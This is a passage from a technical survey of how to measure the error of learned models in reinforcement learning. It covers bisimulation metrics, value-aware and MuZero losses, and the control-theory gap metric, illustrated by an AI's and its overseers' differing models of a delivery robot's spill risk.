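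Over many steps, the result depends on whether small differences grow. Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein distance, and let K_R be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between states. Let K be the factor by which a step can multiply the distance between two nearby starting points, taking whichever of the two models has the smaller factor. For a fixed way of acting, Asadi and colleagues prove that

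gap in value ≤ γ K_R Δ / ((1−γ)(1−γK))

provided that γK is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 if each step halves distances (K = 0.5), 0.9 if it preserves them (K = 1) and 9 if it stretches them by a tenth (K = 1.1). Beyond K = 1.11 there is no bound at all.

The formula follows from the earlier one-step argument by setting L = K_R/(1−γK). *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives the same limit on how steeply the best possible value can change between states, under similar smoothness conditions.

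Those conditions often fail where safety is at stake. Zhu and colleagues warn that bounded rewards do not guarantee a smooth value function. For example, the value may change sharply when a robot moves from one centimetre before the top of a staircase to one centimetre past it. If the value jumps like that, L is very large and total variation can give the better bound. Computing both bounds and using the smaller takes little extra work.

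### Objective mismatch

Lambert and colleagues demonstrated objective mismatch in 2020 on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared each model's likelihood with the average reward a planner earned over ten trials using that model.

Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of states and actions. In a related test on the pole task, reward peaked far from the point in training where prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

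Lambert and colleagues then took a pole-balancing model that achieved a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions changed little except around one moment, when a small change in the predictions had a large effect on control.

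These results are consistent with the simulation lemma, because δ is the largest error anywhere, while likelihood is an average over the data. A planner may depend on a few predictions that barely affect that average. The deliberate search shows that such models exist but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them. The comparison across thousands of models is better evidence on that, though it covers only two simulated tasks and one planning method.

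Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that the same problem had recurred in research on generative world models, which relied on scores for image quality, video quality and physical plausibility. They surveyed how researchers evaluate models but did not measure the mismatch themselves, and they accept that visual quality can go with usefulness in some settings.

### The gap metric in feedback control

Control engineers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. They design a controller using a model of a machine, then connect it to the real machine, so they need to know which differences between the model and the machine will make the controller fail. *Unstable Systems and Feedback* (Zames and El-Sakkary, 1981) introduced the gap metric, a distance between systems that is small exactly when feedback can tolerate the difference.

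Engineers describe a linear system by its transfer function P(s), which gives the response to an input at each frequency ω when s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. Vinnicombe's later version of the metric, the ν-gap, is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²) )

as long as the two systems meet a condition that makes them comparable. Otherwise the distance is 1, the maximum. Where both responses are very strong, the denominator is large, so even a big difference between them counts for little.

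A textbook by Åström and Murray gives two pairs of systems that show why this is useful. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through both pairs, taking the ordinary distance between two systems to be the largest difference between their responses at any frequency.

| Compared with 100/(s+1) | Alone | Under feedback | Ordinary distance | ν-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/(s−1) | One settles, the other grows without limit | Nearly identical | Infinite | 0.02 |
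| 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²) | Nearly identical | One settles, the other is unstable | 4.84 | 0.89 |

Under simple feedback, the input is the target minus the current output, which turns P into P/(1+P). The first pair becomes 100/(s+101) and 100/(s+99), which settle within a fraction of a second at 0.99 and 1.01 times the target. In the second pair, the extra factor delays the response slightly. This is barely noticeable without feedback, but under strong feedback it makes the controller keep correcting too late.

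The textbook gives the second pair's distance as 0.98. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, recalculated it as 0.89 and could not explain the discrepancy. JuliaControl's calculation agrees with Frank's.

Each combination of controller and system has a stability margin between 0 and 1. Bernharsson and Åström's *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane* states that a controller which stabilises one system also stabilises any other whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than this margin. For 100/(s+1) with simple feedback, the margin is 0.71. The ν-gap to 100/(s−1) is 0.02, so the same controller stabilises that system too. The guarantee does not cover the system at a ν-gap of 0.89, and the controller does fail to stabilise it.

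However, a controller can still work on a system whose distance is outside the margin. JuliaControl notes that reducing the feedback strength to a fifth also stabilises the system with the delay. The margin for 100/(s+1) is then only 0.21, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system 0.89 away, yet the controller works on both.

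## Comparing states across two models with bisimulation metrics

In the delivery example, Wasserstein distance gave a useful bound only when the cost of switching the lamp was close to zero. People usually choose such costs by hand. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggest using joint movement for a robot arm and shortest-path length for navigation. A bisimulation metric computes the cost from the rewards and transition probabilities, so the lamp gets a cost of zero without anyone having to decide that the lamp doesn't matter. It can also compare two models with different sets of states.

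### From concurrent processes to decisions

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, which studies programs that run side by side. Milner and Park developed it around 1980 to test whether two processes behave alike. Two states are *bisimilar* if every step from one has a matching step from the other, and the matching steps lead to states that are also bisimilar. Larsen and Skou added probabilities in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards and actions in 2003.

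In a Markov decision process, two states are bisimilar if every action gives them the same reward and the same chance of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This definition sounds circular, but a simple algorithm can find the groups. It starts with all states in one group and splits it wherever the rewards differ. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of moving into one of the current groups, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the delivery example, "delivered, lamp on" and "delivered, lamp off" always stay in the same group. Treating each group as a single state, a form of *state abstraction*, gives a smaller model with the same optimal values.

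But a tiny change in the numbers can break up a group. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) illustrate this with four states in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In a version with concrete numbers, a robot stands in doorway A or B, then enters one of two rooms and stays there. One room gives a reward on every step and the other gives none. The chance of entering the room with the reward is 10% from doorway A and 11% from doorway B.

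If the reward is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If it is 0.01, no two of them are, although the doorways' values differ by less than 0.001 at γ = 0.9. The probabilities in real models are usually estimates and rarely match exactly, so exact bisimulation would hardly ever let anyone merge two states.

### A distance between states

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In the scaling that later papers mostly use, it is

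d(s, t) = maxₐ { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, W is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions of the next state, using d as the distance between individual states. The distance d is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

Since d appears on both sides of the formula, we compute it in rounds. All distances start at zero, and each round applies the formula to the previous round's distances. The table shows these rounds for the doorways, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in the reward room.

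| Round | Paying room to empty room | Doorway A to doorway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.055 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.09 |

In the first round, only the rewards count. In the second, the transport step turns doorway A's prediction (10% paying, 90% empty) into doorway B's (11% paying, 89% empty). The smallest change that does this moves 1% of the probability from the empty room to the paying room. The rooms were 1 apart after the first round, so the transport distance between the predictions is 0.01, or 0.009 after discounting. As the distance between the rooms grows towards 10, the transport distance grows towards 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting.

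A later paper by the same authors, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), extends the metric to continuous states, provided rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly from state to state. It also proves that the rounds reach the same answer whatever the starting distances.

The main obstacle is computing time. Each round requires solving a transport problem for each action and each pair of states, and the total time grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take more than 10,000 times as long. Ferns and colleagues also tested a metric that compares only the total probability of reaching each bisimilar group. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster on a 5×5 grid. However, at high discount factors it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance rose, so it was a poor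 guide to which states were nearly alike.

### What the distance guarantees

The distance limits how much the best achievable values of two states can differ:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

We can see why by computing the values and the distances side by side, starting both at zero. If, after some round, no two values differ by more than the distance between their states, then moving probability from one state to another changes the expected value by at most the amount moved times that distance. The expected values of two predictions therefore differ by at most the transport distance between them, and after adding the difference in reward, the bound still holds in the next round. The bound is exact for the doorways, whose values of 0.9 and 0.99 differ by the full distance between them.

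Papers scale these distances differently. Ferns and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward term by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances at most 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1. With that scaling, the doorways are 0.009 apart, and dividing this distance by 1 − γ gives a bound on the difference between their values.

### Two models with different states

Ferns and colleagues compare states within one model. By 2006, Phillips had extended this to two models by putting all their states into one larger model. This works, but predictions from the two original models never share a state, so the total variation distance between them is always 1 and doesn't help simplify the calculation.

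Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, compare the models directly. For a state s in the first model and a state s′ in the second, their distance is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) }

The models need the same actions and discount factor, but their states can differ. The AI's model could include the lamp, for instance, while the overseers' model leaves it out. To compute the distance:

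1. Put both models' rewards on the same scale and match up their actions.
2. Set the distance to 0 for every pair made up of one state from each model.
3. Apply the formula to every pair, using the previous round's distances as costs.
4. Repeat until the remaining error is small compared with the tolerance.
5. Read off the distance between the two starting states, and note which action produced the maximum.

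Tao and colleagues prove that after n rounds the remaining error is at most γⁿR/(1−γ), where R is the largest difference between the two models' rewards for the same action, over all pairs of states. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this bound is 3.5 after 10 rounds and 0.05 after 50. The distances only rise from round to round, so stopping early makes the models look closer than they are. Adding the bound to the result ensures that the distance is not underestimated.

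Reversing the order of the models doesn't change the distance, and the triangle inequality holds across three models:

d(first, second) ≤ d(first, third) + d(third, second)

This is useful when nobody knows which of two models is right. If the third model is the true environment, and the AI's model and the overseers' model are 4.4 apart, then at least one of those two is 2.2 or more from the true environment.

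As before, the distance limits the difference in optimal value, so |V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′). It also limits the regret from using a policy designed in one model when the other is right. If the states differ, one first assigns each state s′ of the second model to a state f(s′) of the first, ideally the nearest, and takes the action that the policy prescribes there. Tao and colleagues prove that

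regret in second model ≤ [2 × largest d(f(s′), s′) + (1+γ) × largest regret in first model] / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, a policy that is optimal in the first model loses at most 2 in the second if every state is within 0.1 of its match. If the policy already loses up to 0.1 in the first model, the limit rises by 1.9. The added 1.9 is very loose. When the two models are identical, the policy loses the same amount in both, but the formula allows 19 times as much in the second.

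The same method can compare a model with a simplified version of itself. If each state has a representative within ε of it, replacing the states with their representatives changes the optimal values by at most ε/(1−γ). This bound is half the one that earlier work obtained from the metric within a single model.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, one can estimate them from samples. To keep the error in the distance below ε with probability 1 − α, Tao and colleagues call for at least

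K = ln(2/α) γ²R²|S|² / (2ε²(1−γ)⁴)

samples of each action in each state. For 20 states, with γ = 0.9, R = 1, ε = 1 and α = 0.05, that comes to about 6 million. The proof also controls the error in only one transition probability at a time. Making all of them accurate at once, for two models with 20 states and five actions each, roughly triples the number. The formula is a worst case, but it suggests that a guaranteed distance is out of reach for most models learned from data.

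Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on random models with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound on regret held in every trial, as the proof implies. Song and colleagues' 2016 measure of the distance between models was sometimes smaller than the actual regret, so it can't serve as a bound. The new bounds on the error from merging or estimating states were also much tighter than those from the older metric. The tests were small, and none of the models came from a real system.

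### The delivery example

To apply the metric to the delivery, we attach each payoff to the state in which the trip ends. The distance between two end states is then the difference between their payoffs. "Delivered, lamp on" and "delivered, lamp off" are at distance 0, and a safe, fast delivery is at distance 110 from a spill. The trip takes one step, so γ can be 1 and the calculation ends after two rounds.

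For the fast route, the transport step turns the AI's prediction into the overseers' like this:

| Probability | From (AI's model) | To (overseers' model) | Cost per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | all four outcomes | the same outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| 36% | delivered, lamp off | delivered, lamp on | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | delivered, lamp off | spilled, lamp on | 110 | 4.4 |

The slow route gives a distance of 0, because its value is 8 in both models and the lamp carries no penalty. The maximum over the two routes is therefore 4.4, which is the true gap in the value of the fast route, whereas total variation gave 44. If the overseers agreed that the spill rate is 1%, the distance would fall to 0 even though the lamp probabilities still differed.

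The distance is still only an upper limit on the difference between the best values, which are 8.9 in the AI's model and 8 in the overseers' model. Regret is again at most twice the distance.

### Actions nobody would take

Suppose the robot could also drop the container down a stairwell, with a 90% chance of a spill in the AI's model and 50% in the overseers'. If the payoffs are the same as on the fast route, the drop is worth −89 in the AI's model and −45 in the overseers'. Neither side would ever choose it, but it raises the distance between the models from 4.4 to 44 because the formula takes the maximum over all actions. It therefore helps to note which action produced the maximum.

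Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, argues that this pessimism makes the metric too strict for many practical problems. The remedy is to compare states under one policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t); d_π)

Here r_π and P_π are the policy's average reward and transition probabilities. The resulting distance bounds the difference in the policy's own value, so |V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t). Tao and colleagues also extend this version to two models. In the delivery example, the distance is 0 for "always slow" and 4.4 for "always fast", with or without the stairwell.

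But comparing the models under one policy, or only a few, can hide a dangerous difference. Castro accepts that the worst case is the right one to consider when the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour. A reasonable compromise is for an AI and its overseers to compute the full distance first, then remove an action only if both agree that the robot will never take it.

A policy can also make irrelevant details affect the distance between states. If the robot takes the slow route when the lamp is on and the fast route when it is off, the two lamp states lead to different rewards, so they are no longer at distance 0 under that policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an optimal policy can have this effect. When two actions are equally good overall but give different immediate rewards, the policy can choose between them according to an irrelevant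 detail.

### Equal values without bisimilarity

Bisimilar states always have the same optimal value, but the converse is false. In Castro's example, two states each have an optimal value of 10K at γ = 0.9, for any reward K, but the best action is a in one state and b in the other. The metric compares a with a and b with b, so it puts the states 10K apart, and this distance grows without limit as K increases. A "lax" version pairs each action with the most similar action in the other state, which reduces the distance to 0. Tao and colleagues prove that a lax version of their metric also bounds the difference in optimal value between two models, even if the models have different sets of actions.

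Bisimulation is therefore stricter than value equivalence, which is sometimes an advantage. The model in which the fast route is certain to be worth 4.5 is value equivalent to the overseers' model, but the metric puts the two 10.45 apart, because turning one prediction into the other means moving 95% of the probability by 5.5 and 5% of it by 104.5. The metric detects this difference only if the payoffs are assigned to the end states. If someone averages them into a single reward for choosing the route, that reward is 4.5 in both models, so the distance is 0 and no longer reflects the risk of a spill.

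If both models are small tables and there are only a few policies to check, computing each policy's value in both models is easier and more precise. The metric is more useful when the states don't correspond, when there are too many policies to list, or when the goal is to find which pairs of states account for a difference.

### Faster computation

*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a fixed policy, the bisimulation distance is itself an optimal transport distance between the two models' distributions over whole sequences of events. Suppose the two models run side by side and the discounted differences in reward are added up. The distance is the smallest expected total that any pairing of their random outcomes can give, as long as neither model's next step depends on the other's future.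 In the delivery example, the best pairing makes every trip that spills in the AI's model also spill in the overseers' model. The two runs then differ on 4% of trips, by 110 each time, which again gives a distance of 4.4.

Under this view, the calculation becomes a linear program over pairs of states. Calo and colleagues solve it by combining value iteration with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast approximate method for transport problems. They report that this is significantly more efficient than the best earlier methods for computing the metric. The method still requires a list of the states, so it can't be used with camera images.

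### Learning the metric from data

For images, researchers train a neural network called an *encoder* to turn each observation into a point, so that the distance between two points approximates the metric. The training compares pairs of observations and adjusts the encoder to make

distance now ≈ difference in reward + γ × distance between next states

The transport step is the hard part, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid it. Castro's method assumes that each action has only one possible result, so there is one pair of next states to compare. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC; Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that predictions follow a bell curve, for which a related transport distance has a simple formula. MICo (2021) samples the two next states independently.

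Independent draws take little computation, but they give a state a positive distance from itself. In two independent trips on the fast route in the overseers' model, exactly one spills 9.5% of the time, so the model's distance from itself is 10.45. Its distance from the AI's model by the same method is only 6.49. Both figures are valid upper limits on a gap in value, but using them to judge similarity would make the overseers' model seem more like the AI's than like itself.

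Later work on MICo describes states by a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two things are. The usual way to turn a kernel into a distance removes the self-distances. Subtracting the average of the two models' self-distances from 6.49 leaves 0.18. Identical models are now at distance 0, but 0.18 is far below the true difference in value of 4.4, so the distance is no longer an upper bound on that difference.

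### How well the learned versions work

Luo and colleagues tested five such methods on simulated robots, adding distractions such as random noise and background videos of driving to what the robots observe. They used 20 tasks in which the robot receives numerical measurements and 14 in which it receives images, for a total of 370 combinations of task and distraction. For comparison, they included two methods that learn no metric. These were SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output, a technique called self-prediction.

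The metrics made less difference than earlier papers suggested. SimSR, a descendant of MICo, did best on numerical tasks, and RAP, which combines ideas from MICo and DBC, did best on images. But the study used RAP's published settings, which almost switch off its metric learning. SAC and DeepMDP performed well throughout, and DBC was consistently the worst. The greyscale background videos that earlier studies relied on were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background.

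Luo and colleagues then added layer normalisation, which rescales the encoder's output, to each method on six of the numerical tasks. The averages below come from their results for each task, where the maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Learns a metric | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
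| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

With this one change, DeepMDP matched SimSR without learning a metric. SimSR already normalises its output in another way and uses self-prediction. Its scores fell when Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction.

A good score doesn't prove that an encoder ignores distractions, so the study also measured this directly. The *denoising factor* compares the average distance between random pairs of observations (N) with the average distance between pairs that differ only in the distraction (D):

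denoising factor = (N − D) / (N + D)

A perfect encoder has a factor of 1. If N is 1 and D is 0.2, the factor is 0.67. Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric alone. This encoder filtered out some of the distraction, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the metric to self-prediction generally didn't improve results further. This is fairly strong evidence that the metric was not the main source of the earlier gains, at least for simulated robots that learn with SAC.

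Learned metrics can also collapse when rewards are sparse. If every reward in the data is the same, an encoder that maps all observations to a single point satisfies the training rule, because the reward difference and both distances are zero. At a spill rate of 1%, 100 fast deliveries have a 37% chance of including no spill. An encoder trained only on spill-free deliveries can satisfy the rule without separating a wet floor from a dry one.

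One remedy for collapse is to add training signals that don't depend on the task's rewards. The original DBC-normed included an extra reward of this kind and a component for inferring the robot's action, but Luo and colleagues left both out to isolate the effect of the metric. Their results don't include a direct measure of collapse. On the image version of a pole-balancing task, the average score over all seven methods fell from 765 to 410 when the reward became sparse, but this drop may not be due to collapse, because sparse rewards make learning harder with or without a metric.

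Anyone who uses a learned metric to compare two models should therefore test it on pairs of observations whose differences they understand. Pictures of the corridor with the lamp on and off should be close together, and pictures with and without a spill should be far apart. The spill pairs need a separate check because the denoising factor averages over random pairs, so an encoder that treats a spill as a safe delivery could still score close to 1 if spills are rare. Users should also check the scale of the distances before reading them as limits on value. SimSR, for example, can't produce a distance above 2, while a spill and a safe delivery should be 110 apart.

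## Estimating value-weighted model error from data

Computing a bisimulation metric or the bound in the simulation lemma requires transition probabilities, but often only samples are available. A learned simulator may generate possible next states without giving their probabilities, and a log of real trips records only the state, the action and what happened next. Samples are still enough to estimate the error in a model's prediction of the next state's value.

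For a value function V, define

gap(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P̂ is the model under test and P is either the real environment or a second model. A *value-aware loss* averages the squared gap over states and actions. In the delivery example, the gap for the fast route is 8.9 − 4.5 = 4.4, so the loss is 4.4² = 19.36. The lamp adds nothing to it.

If both models can generate samples, one can simulate trips in each and estimate the difference between their average payoffs. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.5 requires about 2,800 simulated fast trips in each model, because a rare spill changes the payoff by 110. Finding out which model is closer to reality requires data from real trips.

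### The worst case over value functions

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fitting a model by likelihood is overkill, because it ignores how the planner will use the model. But the right value function is usually unknown until the planning is done. Their loss therefore takes the worst case over a class F of value functions:

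loss = average over (s, a) of the largest gap(s, a)² for any V in F

The result depends heavily on the class. For the fast route in the delivery example:

| Class of value functions | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| Any constant | 0 |
| The agreed payoffs only | 4.4 |
| A spill costs anything from 20 to 200 | 8.4 |
| Any function between −100 and 10 | 44 |

The last row is the same as the total variation bound. If the class contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance. For smaller classes, the Wasserstein distance is only an upper bound on the largest gap, as Zhu and colleagues note.

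A good fit by likelihood also limits the gap, but the limit can be very loose. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how improbable a model makes the real outcomes. The gap is at most the largest absolute value of V times the square root of twice this divergence. If the overseers' model is right, this limit is about 90 for the AI's model, and most of it comes from the lamp.

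The worst-case loss is hard to minimise because each candidate model requires a search for the value function that maximises its loss. The search is manageable when the value functions are weighted sums of known features.

### Using the current value estimate

Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoided the search by using the value functions that planning actually produces. Value iteration starts from a simple estimate and improves it with repeated Bellman updates. In each round, the model only has to give the right average for the current estimate V̂. The method works as follows:

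1. Set V̂ to the best immediate reward in each state.
2. Fit the model by minimising the average of [V̂(s′) − model's expected V̂]² over the recorded next states s′.
3. Use the fitted model for one Bellman update, which gives a new V̂.
4. Return to step 2, adding new data if possible.

Step 2 uses the value of a single real outcome in place of the unknown expected value. The loss therefore includes the randomness of the real outcomes. If the true spill rate is 5%, the payoff of the fast route has a variance of

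0.05 × 0.95 × 110² = 574.75

Even a perfect model has this expected loss, and the AI's model has an expected loss of 574.75 + 19.36 = 594.11. The randomness adds the same amount to both models' expected losses, so it doesn't change which is lower, but it makes the difference hard to detect. The AI's model has a loss 29 lower than the overseers' model on each safe delivery and 939 higher on each spill. It takes about 475 fast trips before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

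Farahmand proves that the fitted model's squared gap approaches that of the best model in the chosen family as the amount of data grows. Ten times as much data reduces the difference between the two by a factor of about 3 to 10, depending on how complex the family is. The paper contains no experiments.

### The MuZero loss and the family it belongs to

MuZero trains its model and its value function together. From a recorded state, it runs the model for several steps along the actions that the program really took. At each step, the loss compares three predictions with targets:

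- the reward, with the real reward
- the policy, with how often the program's search tried each action
- the value, with the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of the value after them

MuZero's loss does not require the model to predict the next board or screen. Grimm and colleagues analyse a variant with squared errors, whereas MuZero sorts values and rewards into categories and scores the predicted probabilities of those categories.

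Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, put the iterative loss and the value part of MuZero's loss into one family with two settings, m and b. The model runs for m steps, and V estimates the value of the state it reaches. The target adds the b real rewards that follow the real state at step m to the estimated value of the real state reached after them. The loss is the average squared difference between V's estimate for the model's state and this target.

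| Loss | m | b | What it can train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value-aware | 1 or more | 0 | The model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | The model, and also the values if the model is deterministic |
| Ordinary value learning | 0 | 1 or more | The values |

### How sampling favours false certainty

Computing a model's expected value exactly is often impossible, so in practice one draws k next states from the model and averages their values. Voelcker and colleagues show that this changes what the loss measures. On average, it is

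gap² + (variance of V in the model) / k + (variance of V in reality)

The last term is the same for every model, but a model can reduce the middle term by predicting less variation than there really is. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss *uncalibrated*, because the model that minimises it can have the wrong expected value even when a correct model is available.

The table below shows the first two terms for the fast route when the true spill rate is 5%.

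| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 100 | Gap² alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% spill (correct) | 574.75 | 143.69 | 5.75 | 0 |
| 1% spill (AI's model) | 139.15 | 49.31 | 20.56 | 19.36 |
| No spills | 30.25 | 30.25 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| Certain outcome worth 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one sample, the correct model has the highest loss. A model in which spills never happen has a much lower loss, even though its expected value is wrong by 5.5. The correct model beats that model only when k is above 19, and beats the AI's model only when k is above 23. Settling the dispute using this loss with a few samples would therefore mean wrongly siding with the AI, and data from more real trips would make that wrong answer look more certain.

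A deterministic model has no variance, so the problem doesn't arise. But the real outcomes are worth 10 and −100, and such a model can match the expected value only if some state is worth 4.5. Programs like MuZero can get around this because their models predict points in a continuous internal space, which may include a point worth 4.5 even if nothing that could happen corresponds to it. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model of this kind can always give the right expected value one step ahead.

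### The correction

The extra variance comes from the model, so one can estimate it by drawing more samples from the model and then subtract it. If s² is the usual sample variance of the k values, with k − 1 in the denominator, the corrected loss is

[average of the k values − value of the real next state]² − s²/k

This correction requires at least two samples. The proof by Voelcker and colleagues subtracts the variance divided by k, as here. The formula in their main text omits a division by k − 1, so it is correct only for two samples. With four, it would subtract three times the correct amount and favour models with too much variation.

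The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. With two samples from the 5% model, it is zero about 90% of the time and 3,025 otherwise.

To compare two models on the same data:

1. Choose the value function before looking at the results.
2. For each record, draw k next states from each model and compute the corrected loss.
3. Average the results separately for each action.
4. Subtract one model's average from the other's. This cancels the randomness of the real outcomes.
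5. Compare the difference with its standard error.

### What the correction leaves unrepaired

After the correction, the correct model and the certain outcome worth 4.5 both have a loss of 0, because the loss, like value equivalence, compares only expected values.

A different score can separate the two models. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, train models with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For a real outcome y and two independent draws X and X′ from the model, it is

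average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The second term lowers the score when predictions are spread out, so a model can't improve its score just by being certain. The correct distribution has the lowest expected score. For the payoff of the fast route, the score averages 5.23 for the correct model, 5.40 for the AI's model, 5.50 for the model without spills and 10.45 for the certain outcome. Brunzema and colleagues apply the score to predicted states rather than values, so predictions about the lamp would affect their version. On 18 simulated systems and data from an unstable robot, training with this score over many steps gave better long-range predictions than training with the usual one-step likelihood.

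The correction also does not make MuZero's loss safe for training the value function. Suppose the model is perfect and the robot always takes the fast route. The loss compares the value of an outcome drawn from the model with the payoff of an outcome drawn independently from reality. The real payoff averages 4.5 whether the model's draw was a safe delivery or a spill, so the uncorrected loss is lowest when the value function gives both outcomes a value of 4.5. The corrected loss no longer pushes the two values together, but it determines only their average.

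*λ-models* (2023) likewise shows that training with MuZero's loss can give the wrong value function in stochastic environments even when the model is correct, although the loss may still perform well in some of these environments. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with ordinary value learning.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that learning with MuZero's loss can take exponentially many samples even when the environment is deterministic and the data cover it well.

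### Tests of the correction

Voelcker and colleagues first used small random problems with 50 states, ten possible next states from each, and a fixed policy. They varied the randomness of the transitions and the capacity of the models, and ran 1,000 problems for each setting. In nearly deterministic problems, the correction made no difference. In the others, the corrected losses reliably gave more accurate values than the alternatives, including models fitted to the full distribution. MuZero's uncorrected loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out highly random.

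The larger test had three tasks with a simulated humanoid and four with a simulated dog. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the results for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. Correcting the iterative loss had only a small effect for either. It made the model's predictions more varied but hardly changed the value error. The correction therefore seems to matter most when the same loss also trains the value function.

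Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. For the humanoid, a deterministic model with the iterative loss did best.

All these agents also used self-prediction. On the humanoid tasks, the agent failed both without self-prediction and with self-prediction alone. Adding the value-aware loss to self-prediction therefore helped, whereas adding the bisimulation metrics tested by Luo and colleagues generally did not.

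### When the value estimate is wrong

Both the iterative loss and MuZero's loss rely on a value estimate that the agent is still learning. Suppose the robot has never spilled anything, and its value estimate for a spill is 10, the same as for a safe delivery. Every spill rate then gives the same expected value, so the loss can't distinguish 1% from 5%. If the estimate for a spill is 0, the calculated gap between the two models is 0.4, which is within the tolerance of 0.5, but the true gap is 4.4.

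A low loss therefore shows only that the model is accurate for the value function used. To check an AI's model, the overseers should compute the loss with the agreed payoffs, and perhaps with a range of spill costs, instead of with the AI's own value estimate.

Value-aware losses also performed poorly in early work with deep networks. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) responded with a loss called VaGraM, which keeps the ordinary squared error but weights it by how steeply the estimated value changes. For small errors,

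V(predicted state) − V(real state) ≈ slope of V × (predicted state − real state)

Suppose a robot is moving past a stairwell, and the value function changes by 1 per metre along the corridor and by 50 per metre towards the stairs. An error of 0.1 metres has a squared error of 0.01 in either direction. Weighting by the squared slope leaves this at 0.01 along the corridor but raises it to 25 towards the stairs. The loss uses the slope at the real next state, so it does not depend on value estimates for strange states that a bad model might predict.

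VaGraM still needs a roughly correct value estimate, and a slope describes only small changes. If the value is flat up to the edge of the stairs and then drops, the slope just before the edge is zero, so an error that sends the robot over the edge gets no weight. There is also no slope between a spill and a safe delivery unless the model represents them as points on a continuous scale.

The case for avoiding the iterative loss has weakened since 2022. Voelcker and colleagues found the loss stable with a newer model design, and it performed at least as well as MuZero's loss on their tasks.

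*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) compares the model's predicted value with a cautious target, the lowest estimated value within a distance ξ of the state that a maximum-likelihood model predicts. If the two models' predicted states are within ε of each other and the estimated value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the predicted value and the target differ by at most L(ε + ξ). With L = 5 per metre, ε = 0.01 metres and ξ = 0.1 metres, the bound is 0.55. The method protects against small errors in position, but it still relies on the learned value estimate.

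### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

Even with a good value estimate, a model trained this way may be accurate only for policies close to the one that produced its data, as He and colleagues found for MuZero. All three of their tasks were deterministic, so the calibration problem could not have caused the inaccuracy.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
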